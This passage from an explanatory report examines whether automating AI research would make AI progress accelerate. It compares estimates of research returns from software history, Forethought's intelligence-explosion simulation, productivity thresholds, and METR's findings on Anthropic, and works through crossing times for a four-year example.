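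Measuring over shorter periods could distinguish strong feedback from a one-time doubling. Under strong feedback, AI covers 0.9 orders of magnitude in the first half of the second year and 1.5 in the second half, while a one-time doubling gives 1.0 in each half. To detect that difference, an outside group would need a capability or loss figure every month or two, the training and research compute behind each model, and the dates researchers began using it. METR could not have detected it, because the interval on a full year of Anthropic's data was as wide as 1.5 to 2.8. A third year of data would resolve the question, but under strong feedback AI would have crossed the range by then.

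## Which parameter values make the effect large

Company records from 2026 are not yet enough to distinguish a one-time jump from a growth rate that keeps rising, so forecasts depend on parameter estimates. The best-studied parameter is r, the returns to research. Once AI does all the research, r must be above 1 for better software alone to keep progress accelerating.

### What past software research implies about r

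*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fits Jones's growth equation to the history of several kinds of software. For each kind, r is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles.

| Field | Period | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 (90% interval) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 (90% interval) |
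| Programs that solve logical constraints (SAT solvers) | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 (90% interval) |
| Linear programming (a standard optimisation method) | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 (90% interval) |
| Stockfish (a chess program) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the first four rows each rest on a single observation, the average rate of progress over the whole period. One observation cannot determine the equation's four unknown parameters, so Erdil and colleagues combined it with deliberately vague prior assumptions. They measured research input by counting the people who had published papers on the subject.

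The Stockfish estimate is the only one below 1, and it is based on by far the best data. The project's volunteers record every test of a proposed change, and the data include 255 measurements of the program's strength. Tadepalli's shortcut of dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input would give 55% / 23%, or about 2.4, nearly three times the estimate from the full analysis. The shortcut requires steady growth, but much of Stockfish's progress came in one jump in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network.

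The input is even harder to measure. A count of computer vision authors leaves out compute and the people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped. AI researchers had far more compute for experiments every year, so some of the progress that the equation attributes to extra people came from extra compute. This makes estimates of r too high for a case in which compute stops growing. But most estimates ignore progress made after pretraining, which makes them too low. People also move into fields that are already going well, so growth in research input may partly be a result of progress.

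When Erdil and colleagues applied their methods to productivity in the whole American economy, 67 years of data contained about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent years would have, because the number of researchers and productivity had risen so closely together. The data did not even show convincingly that more researchers led to more productivity.

The same difficulty affects estimates of how quickly AI progress would accelerate, which depend on λ − β. For computer vision, the 90% interval is 0.29 to 6.0 for λ and 0.22 to 4.1 for β. The 0.39 example uses a λ of 1.40, which is oddly high and comes from estimates of this kind, so little evidence supports it.

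Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, extended the analysis to language models. Their central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals reach well below 1. They conclude that the debate relies on weak data and badly specified models, and that experiments designed to settle it would help more than further analysis of old data.

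### From 1.4 to 1.2 by way of 4

Relying heavily on the same historical estimates, Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that the returns to AI software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden then asked how fast and how large that acceleration would be. They started from the figure for computer vision and adjusted it five times.

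| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI researchers more capable, which is worth more than having more of them | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other improvements after pretraining also count | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The largest possible training run stops growing | 1.7 |
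| Improvements become harder to find before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

Because of the third and fourth adjustments, this r describes returns to research labour with compute held fixed. It already includes a discount for scarce compute, so progress accelerates if r is above 1.

The final value is close to the starting one only because large upward and downward corrections, most of them guesses, nearly cancel. The first correction, a doubling, is a compromise between a factor of about 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 and changing nothing else would lower the final r to 1.0, exactly the threshold. Forethought allows for this uncertainty with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

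### Forethought's simulation

The simulation starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold at that moment, and compute stays fixed from then on. Besides r, the simulation needs three inputs:

- The initial speed-up of software progress, compared with 2020 to 2024, is between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.
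- The distance to the limits of software is between 6 and 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. One year corresponds to roughly one order of magnitude of effective compute.
- The response of software progress to extra parallel labour is between 0.15 and 0.6. This is λ multiplied by the weight on labour, which again discounts for scarce compute.

Several methods gave higher values for the initial speed-up than the median of 8. Five AI researchers estimated how much this amount of AI labour would speed up total progress, and their average answer implies a tenfold speed-up of software. When they estimated the separate sources of the gain, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. A simple economic model gives a 15-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure partly because weaker AI systems would already have sped up research and found the easier improvements.

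As software approaches its limits, r falls in equal steps to zero, so even a run that begins with strong acceleration eventually slows down.

The simulation draws the four inputs at random many times. In 57% of the runs, software alone produces more than three years of AI progress within one year, and in 18% it produces more than ten. Since software has supplied about half of recent progress, it must improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of total progress in one year. The shares are similar when the simulation allows for retraining. In a version where AI help builds up gradually over five years, the shares are 59% and 32%, although that version also uses higher values for r and for the distance to the limits.

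Forethought does not rank the inputs by importance, but its equations make them easy to compare. With every input at its median, the first year brings a little over four years of progress. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their medians.

| Input | Progress in the first year at the low end | At the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (0.4 to 3.6) | 1 year | 11 years |
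| Initial speed-up (2 to 32) | 1 year | 6.5 years |
| Distance to limits (6 to 16 years) | 3.5 years | 5 years |

The response to parallel labour hardly changes the result, because the median value of r is close to 1. When r is near 1, the pace changes little whatever the response is.

r has the largest effect on any single run, but it has little effect on the published percentages because its range includes both strong slowdowns and strong accelerations. If the pace jumped at the start and then stayed constant, the range for the initial speed-up alone would give a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in one year and a 17% chance of more than ten, almost the same as the full simulation. The published percentages therefore depend mainly on the estimated size of the initial jump.

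This affects crossing times because the simulation begins inside the human range. Its AI researchers are as good as a company's existing staff, and Redwood Research estimates that the best researchers are another 2.5 orders of magnitude away. At the median initial pace, software progress alone would cover that distance in about seven and a half months if the pace never changed, six months if r is 1.2, and two and a half months if r is 3.6. If r is 0.4, it would take decades, but only because the simulation holds compute fixed. If physical compute kept growing by half an order of magnitude a year, that growth alone would cover the distance in five years.

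### How far away are the limits?

The range for the limits is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden compare AI with human learning, which they estimate takes about 10^24 operations over a lifetime. They suppose that training an AI researcher takes 10^28 operations, and allow for a gap of two to six orders of magnitude. They then list ways learning could be more efficient than in people, such as more data, more relevant and better-prepared data, freedom from the physical constraints of a brain, and better learning algorithms. Multiplying their low guesses gives four more orders of magnitude, and multiplying their high guesses gives 14. They reduce the 14 to ten because it seems extreme and some of the gains may overlap.

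This range of 6 to 16 is probably too narrow. Every factor on the list is at least threefold, so even the low end requires AI researchers to match human learning and then achieve every listed improvement. This excludes the possibility that software stalls before it becomes as efficient as a person. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whose objections Forethought cites, doubt that a purely software-driven explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. If there were a one-in-four chance that the limits are less than three years of progress away, the 57% would fall to about 43%. A new approach to AI could also allow gains well beyond 16 orders of magnitude.

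The gradual fall in r is also a guess, as Forethought acknowledges. Returns could collapse long before software reaches its limits if large improvements need experiments that nobody has enough chips to run, or they could stay high until software is within a factor of ten of those limits.

If returns do fall gradually, even a limit slightly above the best human researcher would slow down the last part of the crossing.

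### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues put the gain in research productivity at about 9% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, short of their 15% threshold. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

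They set the first number to 1 because algorithmic efficiency has grown about as fast as the effort behind it. Efficiency has tripled every year, and research staff and compute for experiments have each roughly tripled every year too.

The third number is 6.5, from the relation between models' training compute and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ten times the effective compute raises the score by about 15 points, so one more point takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. (The exact figure is nearer 17%, because the model treats small percentages as logarithms.) With returns of 1, this requires about 15% more research effort, which gives the threshold:

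1 × 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1

There is almost no direct evidence on the second number, the response of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by comparing two Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, together with Anthropic's coding agent, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4.

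Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. It also measures the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. If staff account for a third of research effort and everything else stays the same, quadrupling their output raises total effort by about 59%, or 3% per point.

However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight points, each of those points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. This is why Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

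The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. It comes from the same shortcut that gave too high a value for Stockfish, and it depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. If research effort has tripled every year but algorithmic efficiency has grown only 1.5-fold a year, the lowest estimate Cunningham and colleagues collect, the threshold rises to about 42%. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess for the whole training process, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% is already enough. But the effort behind that faster progress may also have more than tripled each year, which would push the threshold back up.

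In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because they do not know how much the agents cost relative to everything else. If the growth was large enough to matter, research effort has been growing faster than they assume, and the returns to it are lower.

An experiment on one research task also suggests that extra AI labour soon adds little. METR asked agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars in a run. People improved the same program at about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents seem to use up the easy improvements quickly, so running more of them is a poor substitute for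 making them better.

### What the study of Anthropic changes

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled came out after this calibration. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links, and the finding has different implications for each.

Davidson thinks the first link, from more capable AI to more research labour, is much stronger than he had believed. According to METR, AI added a great deal of labour at Anthropic while capability scores rose by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress. Davidson would have expected that much extra labour to require a larger rise.

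The second link runs from more labour to more total research effort, which also includes compute for experiments. Davidson considers this link only slightly stronger than before. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless. But we would also expect a doubling if scarce compute eventually limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. The finding also doesn't show how much algorithmic progress would remain if training runs stopped growing.

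Davidson thinks the third link, from research effort back to more capable AI, has strengthened modestly. AI was probably not the only cause of the acceleration, so the same effort may have produced more progress than it used to.

The first and third links are alternative explanations of the same acceleration. If AI didn't supply much extra labour, research must have become more productive for some other reason, which would also strengthen the loop. Davidson allows one exception, that hiring or compute for experiments may also have grown faster, and Tadepalli's analysis suggests that research compute did. If faster compute growth explains most of the acceleration, both links could be about as strong as people thought before the study.

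Davidson concludes that accelerating progress is more likely than he used to think, but that it "could still go either way". He is more confident that full automation of AI research will come sooner, because AI already helps more than he expected and is improving faster.

### The four-year example with weak, moderate and strong feedback

These estimates make it possible to put explicit values of r into the four-year example. The calculations with METR's automation formula and with different values of σ assumed that growth in staff and compute offsets the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, however fast the crossing is. That is too generous. In a fast crossing, researchers reach the difficult improvements before the additional people and chips arrive. A better assumption is that ordinary growth offsets the difficulty only along the old trend:

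growth of algorithmic efficiency = 0.5 × M^λ × 10^(−βd)

Here M is the factor by which AI has multiplied research labour since entering the human range, and d is the number of orders of magnitude by which algorithmic efficiency is ahead of its old trend. As before, β is λ / r, and physical compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. A low λ can reflect duplicated work, scarce compute for experiments, or both.

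The weak case uses Stockfish's r and METR's automation formula, which raises research labour ninefold. The moderate case uses the r for computer vision, and the strong case uses the top of that r's 90% interval. In both the moderate and strong cases, research labour rises steadily to 100 times its starting level.

| Case | λ | r | Research labour at the top, relative to entry | Crossing time | Constant-growth estimate is too long by | Basis |
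|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | – | – | Same | 4.0 years | 0 | Calculated for the example |
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.8 | 9 times | 3.5 years | 0.5 years | Calculated for the example |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 1.4 | 100 times | 2.6 years | 1.4 years | Calculated for the example |
| Strong | 1 | 2.4 | 100 times | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | Calculated for the example |
| Full automation from the start | 1.40 | 1.39 | AI does all the research throughout | 1.5 years | 2.5 years | Values of λ and r from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*; time calculated |
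| Davidson's 2023 simulation | – | 1.25 for software | Set by the simulation | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | Davidson's result, scaled from an eight-year estimate to four |

Davidson's simulation also includes faster hardware progress and faster human investment, so its agreement with the moderate case is partly a coincidence.

The value of r matters less for crossing the human range than the debate about it suggests. It matters mainly after researchers have made a lot of extra progress, and for much of the crossing they have not yet done so. If research labour rises 100-fold and λ is 0.5, raising r from 0.8 to 2.4 shortens the crossing from 2.9 years to 2.4. If λ is 1, the same change shortens it from 2.7 years to 1.7. The amount of labour matters at least as much. In the moderate case, replacing the 100-fold rise with the ninefold one lengthens the crossing from 2.6 years to about 3.4.

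The cases also differ greatly in how fast AI is improving when it reaches the top, with total growth of 1.3 orders of magnitude a year in the weak case, 2.1 in the moderate case and 6 in the strong one. In a forecasting study METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave 8%. A tripling would fall between the moderate and strong cases. Those forecasts predate the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic, so the same people might well give higher figures now.
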